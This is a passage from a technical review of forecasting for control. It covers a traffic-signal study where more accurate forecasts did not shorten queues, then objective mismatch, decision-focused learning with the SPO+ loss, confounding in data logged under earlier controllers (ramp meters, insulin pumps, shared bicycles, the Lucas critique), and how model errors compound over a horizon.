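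Long and colleagues also produced ranges by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to size a range so that it covers a chosen share of outcomes. The 90% range covered 90.72% of all outcomes but only 75.66% of those in which demand was high. Coverage is an average too, and here it was worst in heavy traffic, where a controller most needs it. However, a controller could not have widened its ranges for exactly the high-demand cases, because they are known only afterwards.

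To measure the effect on decisions, Long and colleagues simulated 7 to 8 a.m. on each test day. Three of their controllers used the same planner, which tries every available combination of signal phases for the next 60 seconds. One version assumed that no more cars would arrive, one used the forecast, and one received the true future departures. The last is an oracle test, which shows whether a perfect forecast would improve the controller's decisions. The table gives averages over the seven days. One vehicle-second is one vehicle queuing for one second.

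| Controller | Queue, vehicle-seconds | Vehicles leaving the network | Road-time at 80% of capacity or more | Travel time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 1,069,814 | 2,968 | 13.63% | 247.0 |
| MaxPressure | 851,685 | 3,073 | 9.59% | 170.2 |
| Planner assuming no arrivals | 851,022 | 3,103 | 10.37% | 182.4 |
| Planner with the forecast | 902,821 | 3,028 | 10.33% | 171.8 |
| Planner with the true future | 879,866 | 3,090 | 9.97% | 183.2 |

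Queues were 6.09% longer with the forecast than without one. The 95% interval runs from 12.94% longer to 1.15% shorter, and queues were shorter with the forecast on three of the seven days. When the planner was given the true future traffic instead, queues were 3.39% longer than with no forecast, with an interval from 7.24% longer to 3.08% shorter. On average, queues were shortest when the planner had no forecast and wrongly assumed every morning that traffic would stop arriving.

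The study found a real gain in forecast accuracy but no visible improvement in queues. Both intervals include zero, so it doesn't show that forecasts harm signal control either. The oracle result also suggests that even more accurate forecasts would not have helped this controller much.

### Where the forecast's value went

Part of the reason is that the planners had a choice at only two of the nine junctions. Long and colleagues audited the signals and found that the other seven each had only one distinct phase that served any traffic. The two had eight each, which gives 64 combinations for the whole network. Every difference between the three planners came from decisions at those two junctions. A forecast that improves mainly on roads where no decision depends on it will score better without changing the decisions.

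The audit also found timing leakage, the use of information that a controller would not yet have. An earlier version used each minute's complete count to forecast that same minute, and its oracle counted some current arrivals twice. Long and colleagues corrected both errors by forecasting from the last complete minute and subtracting the cars already seen. Queues still didn't improve, so leakage was not the only problem.

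The early forecasts also gave only the total traffic on each entry road. The controller couldn't determine from a total whether cars would turn or go straight on, and these movements may need different signal phases. Forecasting each movement separately fixed this, but again didn't shorten the queues.

Long and colleagues tested whether the planner could use information about the future at all. They built an artificial junction with two similar queues and a burst of traffic about to join the second. Without information about the future arrivals, the planner gave the first queue a green light. With it, the planner chose the second, and its internal cost fell 61.5%, from 3,195.8 to 1,230.0. The search therefore works when the future matters and the planner has a choice. But the cost is the planner's own estimate, in a case designed to make the future matter, so the result isn't evidence of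 a benefit on real roads.

Two other explanations have not been ruled out. The first is that the planner's queue model does not match the simulator. The model divides a green light among competing movements in proportion to their queues, but the simulator serves cars in order of arrival, and in one test the two differed by 2.5 vehicles after one step. The second is that more information may have led the planner to act more aggressively on a biased model. Long and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it separately.

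The problem may also lie in the planner's objective, which was to minimise queues plus a penalty for roads more than 80% full. Given the true future, the planner reduced the time roads spent more than 80% full by 3.78%, though the interval for this reduction includes zero too. The objective allowed it to accept longer queues in exchange for fewer nearly full roads, and it may have done so.

The study covers one city in one month, with seven test days and a simplified queue simulation. The oracle was given the times when cars set out but not when they reached the edge of the network. The planner also held one choice of phases for the full 60 seconds. The results are therefore weak evidence about networks with a real choice of phases at most junctions. Nguyen and colleagues reported a large gain in Ingolstadt from improving the model of how queues respond to the lights, rather than the forecast.

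The oracle test takes little effort, and an engineer can run it before improving a forecast. On two validation days, giving the controller the true future lengthened queues by 1.38%. Long and colleagues treated this as a failed test, then ran the final experiment only to measure how large the negative result was.

### Objective mismatch

Robotics researchers met the same problem in model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of how a machine moves and then plans with it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a conflict between two optimisations:

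$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\quad \text{control: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. The training objective doesn't contain the reward.

One study compared the likelihood that learned models assigned to data with the reward earned by controllers using those models. It tested 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert runs tended to give higher reward, but there was no clear relation when likelihood was measured on data spread across the whole range of states.

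Lambert and colleagues then took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a penalty for any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. A model with a good likelihood score can therefore still perform poorly when used for control. Because the search was deliberate, we can't infer from this result how often ordinary training produces such a model.

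The proposed remedy gives more weight to training data near the path an expert would take. This helped when data were scarce. When the data stayed too close to the expert's path, performance fell, because the planner's random variation carried the cart into states for which the model had little training data. The method also needs a good path in advance, which the controller is usually meant to find.

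A more basic question is what a model must get right for control. Let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest expected future cost from state $s$. The best action minimises

$$L(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

where $L$ is the immediate cost and $\gamma$ the discount on future costs. A wrong model still leads to the best action if it gives the right value of $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s,a]$ for every action, or is wrong by the same amount for all of them. It can be wrong about everything else.

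This explains why ordinary fitting works so well in the linear-quadratic problem that Mania and colleagues studied. There $V^*$ is quadratic and the noise doesn't depend on the action, so a model that predicts the average next state correctly gets the expected value of $V^*$ wrong by the same constant for every action. Gros notes that this problem is an exception. In general, the model that minimises a standard fitting loss does not give the best policy.

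*Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) derives formal conditions for an optimal controller, and *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) does so for predictive models more generally. These conditions are difficult to use because they involve $V^*$, which nobody knows until they have solved the control problem.

### Training on the cost of the decision

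If accuracy is the wrong target, an obvious alternative is to train the model on regret. This is decision-focused learning. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, worked out an influential version for problems of the form

$$z^*(c) = \min_{w \in S} c^\top w$$

In a routing problem, $c$ lists the travel time on each road, $w$ marks the roads a route uses, and $S$ is the set of possible routes. Let $w^*(c)$ be the best route for times $c$. For a forecast $\hat c$, their loss is the regret of the chosen route:

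$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - z^*(c)$$

If several routes tie under the forecast, the loss is based on the worst of them. Otherwise a model could score perfectly by predicting zero for every road, which would make all routes tie.

This loss is hard to train on. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the route unchanged, so the loss stays flat and then jumps, and an algorithm that improves the model in small steps gets no direction to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replaced it with an upper bound that slopes, which they derived in three steps:

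1. Every route that is best under $\hat c$ has the same predicted time, $z^*(\hat c)$. Subtracting $\alpha$ times that time from the route's true time and adding it back changes nothing. Then let the maximum range over all routes instead of only those that are best under $\hat c$, which can only raise the result: $\ell_{\text{SPO}} \le \max_{w \in S}(c-\alpha\hat c)^\top w + \alpha z^*(\hat c) - z^*(c)$.
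2. Set $\alpha = 2$.
3. Replace $z^*(\hat c)$ with $\hat c^\top w^*(c)$, the predicted time of the route that is truly best. No route has a lower predicted time than $z^*(\hat c)$, so this can only raise the result again.

The outcome is the SPO+ loss:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)^\top w + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - z^*(c)$$

It is convex in the forecast, and $2\left(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\right)$ gives a direction for training.

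On a busy evening, the true times are 13 and 12 minutes and forecast A gives 11.5 and 12, so the regret is 1 minute. In the SPO+ loss, the first term is the larger of $13 - 23$ and $12 - 24$, which is −10. The second is $2 \times 12 = 24$ and the third is 12, so the loss is $-10 + 24 - 12 = 2$. The training direction is $(-2, 2)$, and a step against it raises the main road's forecast and lowers the alternative's.

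With two roads, the SPO+ loss is zero when the forecast puts the better road ahead by at least half the true difference. Forecast B does this on all ten evenings, so training with SPO+ would select it, while training with least squares would select forecast A.

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested the SPO+ loss on artificial road grids with 40 road segments. They fitted linear models while making the true relation between inputs and travel times increasingly curved. When the relation was linear or nearly so, SPO+ and least squares performed about equally, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. As the curvature grew, SPO+ generally did best. With 5,000 training examples, a random forest, which is flexible enough to follow the curve, did about as well as SPO+, so enough data and a better model form can help about as much as a better loss.

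Theoretical results are consistent with this pattern. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model's form, SPO+ and least squares lead to the same forecast if the costs vary symmetrically around their mean and a few milder conditions hold. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows that training for the decision gives lower regret when the model is misspecified, but ordinary fitting gives lower regret when the model is well specified and there is enough data.

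### Correcting the errors that affect the plan

A less drastic remedy is to keep the existing model and correct its forecasts. Ordinary calibration checks whether errors average to zero, overall or among similar forecasts. Decision-weighted calibration multiplies each error by its effect on the cost of the chosen plan before averaging.

Suppose a model always forecasts 10 arrivals on a road. Half the time the light is red, 12 cars come, and each extra car has to wait. The rest of the time the light is green with room to spare, so it makes no difference that only 8 cars come. The average error is zero, but the controller underestimates the queue by two cars at every red light.

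Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, writes the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(h,a)^\top (y - \hat y)\,\right] = 0$$

where $h$ is what the controller has observed, $a$ the plan it chose, and $r(h,a)$ the change in the plan's value per unit of forecast error. When the condition holds, the controller values its chosen plans correctly on average. It may still have overlooked a better plan. Checking errors separately at red and green lights would also expose the fault in the example, so weighting is not the only way to find it.

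Preciado tested the idea in November 2026 in a synthetic control problem with 240 possible starting situations. The forecaster predicted the chance of a dangerous event from one signal and ignored position and velocity, which also mattered. Across ten groups of similar forecasts, predicted and actual frequencies differed by an average of about half a percentage point, so the forecaster looked good by the ordinary test. Yet the controller misjudged the expected cost of its chosen plans by about 4% of the total cost.

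Preciado then compared two corrections of equal size, fitted to the same 10,000 cases. The tailored correction used the weights $r$, while the generic one was a regression on the signal, position and velocity that used no knowledge of the controller. The tailored correction cut expected cost by 2.590% and the generic one by 3.239%. The generic correction also did better in all 200 repetitions with fresh data. Both corrections improved the decisions but made the ordinary calibration score worse.

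The comparison somewhat favoured the generic method, because the rule that generated the events used the same kinds of terms as that method. Preciado therefore presents the weighted condition as a way to audit a controller and doesn't claim that it yields better corrections. That seems the right use for it, because the weighting can reveal that forecast errors are distorting the plan, but when the cause is a missing input, adding the input is more direct.

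### The price of a tailored forecast

Training a forecasting model for the decision rather than for accuracy makes most sense when the model is unavoidably too simple and the decision problem will stay the same. This training helps by shifting the model's errors to where they harm the decision least, and where that is depends on the objective and constraints.

Elmachtoub and Grigas give a small example with 20 observations and two roads. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so they give the wrong choice of road for some inputs. The lines trained on regret give the right choice every time but look nothing like the data. They can't be used to predict how long a trip will take, or to choose between either road and a new third one. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the two losses to keep the forecasts closer to reality.

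A change in the task can undo the advantage of decision-focused training. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) reports a test in which models were trained to support shortest-path decisions across a grid, and then the origin and destination changed places. The existing decision-focused methods got much worse. Plain squared-error training held up best because it had given every road equal weight, including roads the old routes never used.

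*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of this research also assumes a fixed set of data and an unchanging objective. The paper offers algorithms with performance guarantees for changing conditions, but its experiment is a small packing problem, which is very different from a working traffic network.

Ordinary accuracy is the safer target when several controllers share a forecast or a city often changes its priorities. In Xuancheng, where accuracy brought no visible gain, a forecast tailored to the planner might offset some of the planner's errors, since the planner kept queues shorter with a false forecast than with a perfect one. But the tailored forecast would suit only that planner, and an engineer who later repaired the queue model would have to retrain the forecasting model too.

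## Training data recorded under an earlier controller

An earlier controller usually acted in response to conditions, such as heavy traffic, that also affected the outcome. A model that doesn't receive these conditions as inputs can attribute their effects to the controller's actions. Its forecasts stay accurate while the earlier controller keeps running, but they can be badly wrong about what a different controller would achieve.

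### A ramp meter that seems to cause delay

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a motorway slip road that lets cars join a few at a time. Suppose that without metering, trips take 10 minutes longer than a typical trip when demand is high and the same time as a typical trip when demand is low. Metering cuts this delay by 4 minutes in both cases, so a negative delay means a faster trip than usual. The two demand levels are equally common. Operators ran the meter in 90% of high-demand periods and 10% of low-demand periods.

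| | Meter on | Meter off |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in high demand | 6 (45% of periods) | 10 (5%) |
| Delay in low demand | −4 (5%) | 0 (45%) |
| Average in the log | 5 | 1 |
| Average if the meter always stayed in this state | 1 | 5 |

A model that receives only the state of the meter predicts 5 minutes with metering and 1 without, as if metering added 4 minutes. The difference has two parts:

$$5 - 1 = \underbrace{-4}_{\text{effect of metering}} + \underbrace{10 \times (0.9 - 0.1)}_{\text{difference in demand}}$$

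An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the mistake. On new data from the same operators, the model's mean squared error is 9, compared with 13 for always predicting the overall average of 3 minutes. No other forecast based on the meter alone has a lower error. But the model predicts an average delay of 1 minute with the meter off, so a controller that relied on it would switch the meter off permanently, and the actual average delay would be 5 minutes.

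Recording demand repairs the model. At each demand level, metered periods have 4 minutes less delay than unmetered ones. To predict the average delay under a new rule, the engineer weights each level by how common it is overall, not by how common it was when the meter was on:

$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid do(m)] = \sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{E}[D \mid m, z]$$

Here $D$ is delay, $m$ the state of the meter and $z$ the demand level. The formula gives the last row of the table.

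A rough record of demand may not be enough. Suppose the operators judged demand correctly from cameras, but the log holds only the readings of a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. Among periods with the same reading, metering still appears to add 0.9 minutes. If the operators had used that sensor instead of the cameras, adjusting for its readings would give the correct answer. An engineer should therefore log the information the earlier controller acted on, including any errors in it.

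Now suppose the operators always metered in high demand and never in low demand. The log then contains only delays of 6 and 0 minutes. High demand might add 10 minutes and metering remove 4, or high demand might add 6 and metering do nothing, or high demand might add 2 and metering add 4. All three explanations fit every row, and more rows recorded under the same rule would not help. The log lacks what statisticians call overlap, which requires each action to sometimes occur in each situation. It would be more informative if the operators had sometimes broken their rule, even if the rule was sensible.

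### The Lucas critique

In the ramp example, metering saves 4 minutes whichever rule the operators follow. The economist Robert Lucas described a harder case, in which the effect of an action depends on the rule behind it. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the practice of fitting a model of the economy to past data and then using it to simulate new policies. Such models had the form

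$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ the policy, $\varepsilon_t$ a random shock and $\theta$ the parameters estimated from the past. Lucas argued that $\theta$ reflects the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If $\lambda$ describes the policy rule, the parameters are really $\theta(\lambda)$, and a new rule changes them. Even a perfect estimate of $\theta$ under the old rule would not be enough.

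One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, suppliers can't immediately tell a general rise in prices from a rise in demand for their own goods, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. While people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% raises output by 1%, and the relation looks dependable in the data. If the government then keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect it and the gain disappears.

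The error can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by treating it as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then present for one. He calculated that firms would respond about 4.5 times as strongly as they would to a permanent credit, because they would invest while the credit lasted. This calculation assumes that firms adjust within a year, and he expected a somewhat smaller ratio with more realistic delays.

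Lucas argued that the models' success at short-term forecasting was no evidence that they could evaluate policies. Forecasters often adjusted a model's intercept after a run of errors in one direction, which kept its forecasts close to recent data. The same applies to a traffic model that engineers refit every week. Refitting keeps the model current with drivers' habits under the existing signals but doesn't show what those habits would be under different ones.

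The Lucas critique matters most when people anticipate the controller. Commuters may leave earlier once they know that a ramp is metered at eight o'clock, whereas a pump's response doesn't depend on expectations about the controller. Lucas thought that economists could still predict how people respond to stable, well-understood rules by estimating how the behavioral parameters $\theta$ vary with the policy parameters $\lambda$.

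### Identifying a machine under feedback

Engineers face the ramp-meter problem in closed-loop identification, which means modeling a machine while its controller is running. Often they can't switch the controller off. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) notes that many precision machines have safety constraints that require feedback.

Suppose the outcome $y$ and the action $u$ follow

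$$y = gu + v, \qquad u = ky + r$$

where $g$ is the effect of the action, $v$ an outside disturbance, $k$ the controller's gain and $r$ a signal that the engineer adds to the action, independently of $v$. A disturbance changes the outcome, and the controller responds, so the action is correlated with the disturbance. With unlimited data, a regression of $y$ on $u$ gives

$$\hat g = \frac{g\sigma_r^2 + k\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_r^2 + k^2\sigma_v^2}$$

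where $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of $r$ and $v$. Let the true effect be $g = -1$ and the gain $k = 0.5$. Without the added signal, the estimate is +2, which is simply $1/k$, the controller's rule in reverse. If the signal has the same variance as the disturbance, the estimate is −0.4. With ten times the variance, it is −0.93.

The engineer can remove the bias by measuring how both $y$ and $u$ respond to $r$. In the example, a unit of $r$ changes $y$ by −0.67 and $u$ by +0.67. Dividing the change in $y$ by the change in $u$ gives the true effect, −1. The motion-control paper applies this method at each frequency. *Non-Asymptotic State-Space Identification of Closed-Loop Stochastic Linear Systems using Instrumental Variables* (2023) explains that measuring only the response of $y$ is enough if the controller's gains are known.

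*Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that a neural network fitted directly to actions and outcomes may not recover the true system even with infinite data. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) fits the network to the external signal instead, which reduces the bias but eliminates it only for linear systems.

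Feedback can also remove overlap. The traffic queue from the discussion of certainty-equivalent control follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t - bu_t + w_t$ with $a = b = 1$. If the controller always sets $u_t = 0.618x_t$, every logged transition satisfies $x_{t+1} = 0.382x_t + w_t$. A model with $a = 0.382$ and $b = 0$, in which extra green time has no effect, therefore fits the log as well as the true model.

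### Insulin that seems to raise blood glucose

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes need it from outside the body. An automated pump delivers a continuous background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses. The pump's controller delivers more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so high doses and high glucose appear together in the data.

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested whether forecasting models learn the effect of insulin correctly from such data. They trained the models on ordinary runs of a simulator of 100 virtual adults whose pumps ran a version of Control-IQ, a commercial controller, and tested them on 20 adults held out of training. They reran each test episode with the same person, history and meals but a different insulin plan, with basal rates from zero to four times the original, and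 compared the predicted change in glucose after four hours with the simulated change.

The table covers the six models whose forecasts responded to insulin. Regret is measured on a standard index of the risk from high or low glucose.

| | Basal insulin | Boluses |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose change per unit in ordinary runs, mg/dL | +65.5 | +7.5 |
| Glucose change per unit when the researchers changed the plan | −11.5 | −3.3 |
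| Forecasts with the right direction of change | 4.7–9.5% | 47.8–85.7% |
| Regret when a model chose the plan | 4.48–4.94 | 1.72–3.85 |
| Regret of keeping Control-IQ's plan | 3.04 | 3.90 |

For basal insulin, the six models predicted the wrong direction of effect more than nine times out of ten, and all six chose worse plans than Control-IQ. A seventh model, designed so that its glucose forecast ignored insulin, predicted the effect of basal changes with less error than any of the six. For boluses, the model that predicted the direction correctly most often also had the highest regret of the six, so getting the direction right does not ensure a good dose.

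The models' inputs included past glucose, which was part of what Control-IQ acted on. They also included the insulin plan for the hours being forecast. In the training runs, Control-IQ had chosen that insulin in response to glucose readings during those hours, so a high insulin rate three hours ahead could be a sign that glucose had risen by then. This can't be the whole explanation, because a simple model that forecast one step at a time from past values also failed. Namazi and Shakeri say their results are consistent with confounding but do not establish a unique cause.

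The trial was also simulated. Its regret figures may be unreliable because the score stops after four hours and ignores insulin still active at that point, which may favour large doses. The finding that the models reversed the effect of basal insulin does not depend on this score.

Real patients' data gave a similar result. In *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023) used about 1.6 million samples from 18 people with automated pumps. Their neural network predicted glucose five minutes ahead more accurately than the alternatives, with a median error 3.5 mg/dL below that of a standard mathematical model. But when they divided each prediction among its inputs, insulin's net contribution over four hours was positive (0.08 ± 0.04), as if insulin raised glucose. People usually take insulin with meals, which do raise glucose,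 and the network had attributed the effect of the meals to the insulin.

This is weaker evidence than the paired simulations, because the method assumes that the inputs are independent, and insulin and meals are not. But the study suggests how a wrong model can score well. People often eat a snack to correct low glucose without logging it, so glucose rises for no recorded reason. The network's largest advantage was in these low-glucose periods, and Emerson and colleagues suspect that the network had adapted to the unlogged snacks.

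### Customers who found no bicycle

Shared-bicycle logs record completed trips and omit people who found no bicycle. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes real demand, the number of people who come for a vehicle, from observed demand, the number who get one. Observed demand can't exceed the supply, so it is a censored record of real demand. The earlier controller here is the operator who decided how many bicycles to place at each station.

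A forecast trained on observed demand can reinforce its own error when it also determines supply. Suppose 16 people want a bicycle on half of all mornings and 8 on the rest, an average of 12. The operator starts by delivering 10 bicycles each morning and later delivers the average number of trips in the log. With 10 bicycles, the log records 10 trips on busy mornings and 8 on the others, an average of 9. With 9 bicycles, the average falls to 8.5. Deliveries approach 8, and the forecast's average error against logged trips approaches zero, while half the customers on busy mornings go without a bicycle.

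Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*, measured the problem with 379 days of rentals in Copenhagen. Nobody knows the real demand, so they treated the recorded rentals as real and removed a fixed share of them on days when an area had run out of bicycles. They compared an ordinary model, the same model trained without those days, and one that used the Tobit likelihood:

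$$\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{uncensored}} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - f_i}{\sigma}\right) \prod_{i\,\in\,\text{censored}} \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - f_i}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded number of rentals, $f_i$ the model's estimate of demand, $\sigma$ the spread of the noise, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ the normal density and cumulative distribution. The model treats the recorded number as an observation of demand on ordinary days and as a lower bound on demand on sold-out days. The table shows the share of variation in the original rentals that each model explained in one area.

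| Rentals removed on sold-out days | Ordinary model | Sold-out days dropped | Tobit likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The correction helps when many customers are missing and slightly hurts when none are. The original rentals were also censored, so the figures can be used to compare the methods but not to estimate how much demand is missing from the real log.

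When a station has no bicycles, some customers walk to the next one, which then records more demand than it otherwise would. Rodrigues (2025) added this movement to the Tobit model in *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling*. In a test on simulated electric-car charging in Copenhagen, the ordinary model explained 40% of the variation in real demand, the Tobit model 43% and the new model 54%. A model trained on the real demand explained 94%, so most of the gap remained.

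Yang and colleagues use the timing of trips instead. If bicycles arrive at an average rate $\lambda$ and each stays for an average time $\bar y$ before someone takes it, then the rate at which customers come is approximately

$$\mu \approx \lambda + \frac{1}{\bar y}$$

For example, if 100 bicycles arrive per hour and each stays for two minutes, about 130 customers come per hour, although the log shows only about 100 trips. The formula applies when more people want to take bicycles than return them. In a simulation with a real demand of 155 customers per hour, its average error was 1.7%, compared with 6.5% for the Tobit model. But both the method and the simulation assume that customers and bicycles arrive independently at constant average rates.

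### The remedies and their assumptions

Confounders, the conditions that affected both the action and the outcome, are usually easiest to record when the earlier controller was software, because an engineer can log every input it used. Human decisions are harder to reconstruct. *FlatASCEND* (2026), which describes a model of hospital records, reports that insulin appeared to raise glucose, and calls the confounding irreducible because doctors prescribe insulin for high glucose. Even complete records need overlap, meaning that they must include different actions taken under similar conditions. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) warns that patients' own dosing habits may not vary enough to reveal the effect of a dose.

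Operators can create overlap by deliberately varying the control. If they set the ramp meter by coin flip for 200 periods, they could estimate its effect with a standard error of 0.7 minutes without recording demand. Average delay would still be 3 minutes, as under the old rule, because the meter would run just as often and saves 4 minutes at either demand level. Few trials can be run with so little harm. Quadrupling a patient's basal insulin to improve a model would be unsafe, for example, and the effects of smaller changes take longer to estimate precisely. A short trial also doesn't address the Lucas critique, because it measures the behavior of drivers who still expect the old rule.

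Where experiments are unsafe, known physical constraints can supply some of the missing information. For example, an engineer can build a model in which insulin can only lower glucose. Emerson and colleagues tested one such model, and its median error was 1.9 mg/dL higher than the unconstrained network's. That seems a small and acceptable loss of accuracy for a model that must choose doses, especially if part of the network's advantage came from unlogged snacks. But the constraint fixes only the direction of the effect, not its size. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020) describes a fixed physiological simulator that responded in the right direction but far too strongly, with predicted glucose falling to zero within three to four hours. A version with a learned component gave more plausible responses. Similarly, if the ramp meter always ran in high demand, knowing that metering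 can't add delay would rule out the +4 explanation but wouldn't determine how much delay metering saves, if any.

Causal estimation can sometimes use variation that nobody planned. Suppose the ramp meter's power fails at random. Delay then averages 5 minutes during failures and 3 minutes otherwise, when the meter runs half the time. The effect of metering is the difference in delay divided by the difference in metering:

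$$\frac{3 - 5}{0.5 - 0} = -4$$

This is the right answer, obtained without any record of demand. Like the engineer's added signal $r$, the power failure is an instrument, a source of variation in the action that affects the outcome only through the action. We can't verify that last condition from the log alone. If storms cause the failures and also add 2 minutes to every trip, the same calculation gives −8, twice the true saving.

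## How small errors accumulate in closed loop

A model can predict the effect of every action correctly and still be slightly wrong about how much traffic arrives. Suppose 20 vehicles a minute join a queue and 18 get through the light, but the model forecasts an inflow of 18, so it predicts that the queue will stay the same length. After 30 minutes, the queue is 60 vehicles longer than forecast.

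Replanning every minute keeps the error from growing that large but does not remove the model's bias. After ten minutes the sensors count 20 more vehicles than at the start, and the model predicts that the queue will stay at that new length. If the road has room for 50 more vehicles, it will be full in 25 minutes. A correct model would predict this immediately, in time to divert traffic. The biased model predicts no overflow until the road is already full. If a diversion then takes ten minutes to work, 20 more vehicles will arrive than the road can hold.

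A constant bias is easy to correct. If recent forecasts were all 2 vehicles too low, an engineer can add 2 to the next one, much as the forecasters Lucas described adjusted their intercepts. Errors that grow as the system moves away from familiar conditions are harder to correct.

### From a steady error to a growing one

Let $\delta_t$ be the distance, after $t$ steps, between the path the system takes and the path it was meant to take, which the training data cover. Each step adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing distance by at most $L$, a factor that includes any correction the controller makes:

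$$\delta_{t+1} \le L\,\delta_t + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta_T \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1})$$

With a new error of 2 vehicles a minute, the largest possible distances are:

| Factor $L$ | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 1.1 | 32 | 115 | 329 |

The queue in the opening example has $L = 1$, so its errors simply add up. If drivers avoid long queues, $L$ is below 1 and the distance levels off at 20. If a long queue blocks the junction behind it and slows its own discharge, $L$ can exceed 1.

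So far $\varepsilon$ has stayed the same. In practice a small error takes the system to a state slightly rarer in the log, where the model has less data and makes a larger error, which takes the system further out. Suppose the one-step error grows by $k$ for each unit of distance. Then

$$\delta_{t+1} \le (L + k)\,\delta_t + \varepsilon$$

If $L = 0.9$ for the road and $k = 0.2$ for the model, the factor is $L + k = 1.1$, and the error bound after 30 minutes is 329 vehicles, compared with 19 if $k = 0$. The road damps errors, but the model's error can grow enough away from its training data to outweigh the damping.

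### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma converts one-step errors into a bound on total reward. Suppose every step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The model's expected reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$, summed over all states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual bound on the gap between predicted and true total reward, for one policy over $H$ steps:

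$$|V - \hat V| \le \epsilon_R H + \epsilon_T\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

The horizon is squared because errors add up twice, first in the predicted state distribution and then in the total reward. After $t$ steps, the model may have put up to $t\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability in the wrong states, and this accumulated error affects the expected reward at that step.

This overshoots, because the misplaced probability can't exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps the true one. Each step preserves at least a share $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap, which gives

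$$|V - \hat V| \le H - (1-\epsilon_R)\,\frac{2}{\epsilon_T}\left(1 - \left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon_T}{2}\right)^{H}\right)$$

Suppose a controller makes a decision every ten seconds, and its model predicts rewards perfectly but assigns 1% of the next-state probability to the wrong states, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$.

| Horizon | Steps, and highest possible reward | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
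| 1 minute | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 17.7 | 14.7 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 646 | 263 |

Over an hour, the usual bound is larger than any possible error. The new bound is still large, and no smaller one is possible under the same assumptions. If a junction always flows freely and earns 1 at every step, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of jamming permanently, the model's prediction for the hour is too low by 263, which is the full error the bound allows. A controller that picks the best policy for a wrong model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

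Most models do far less damage than such bounds allow. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound based on the distance between predicted and true states, which avoids the problem Kara and Yüksel identified, where a near miss can count as completely wrong. The bound held in all 525 test cases, but the typical error was about 29 times smaller than the bound in linear-quadratic control problems and 286 times smaller in synthetic ones. In a few cases the error came within 0.1% of the bound. Such formulas show why horizon matters, but they give a poor estimate of the loss at a particular junction.

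### Copying an expert

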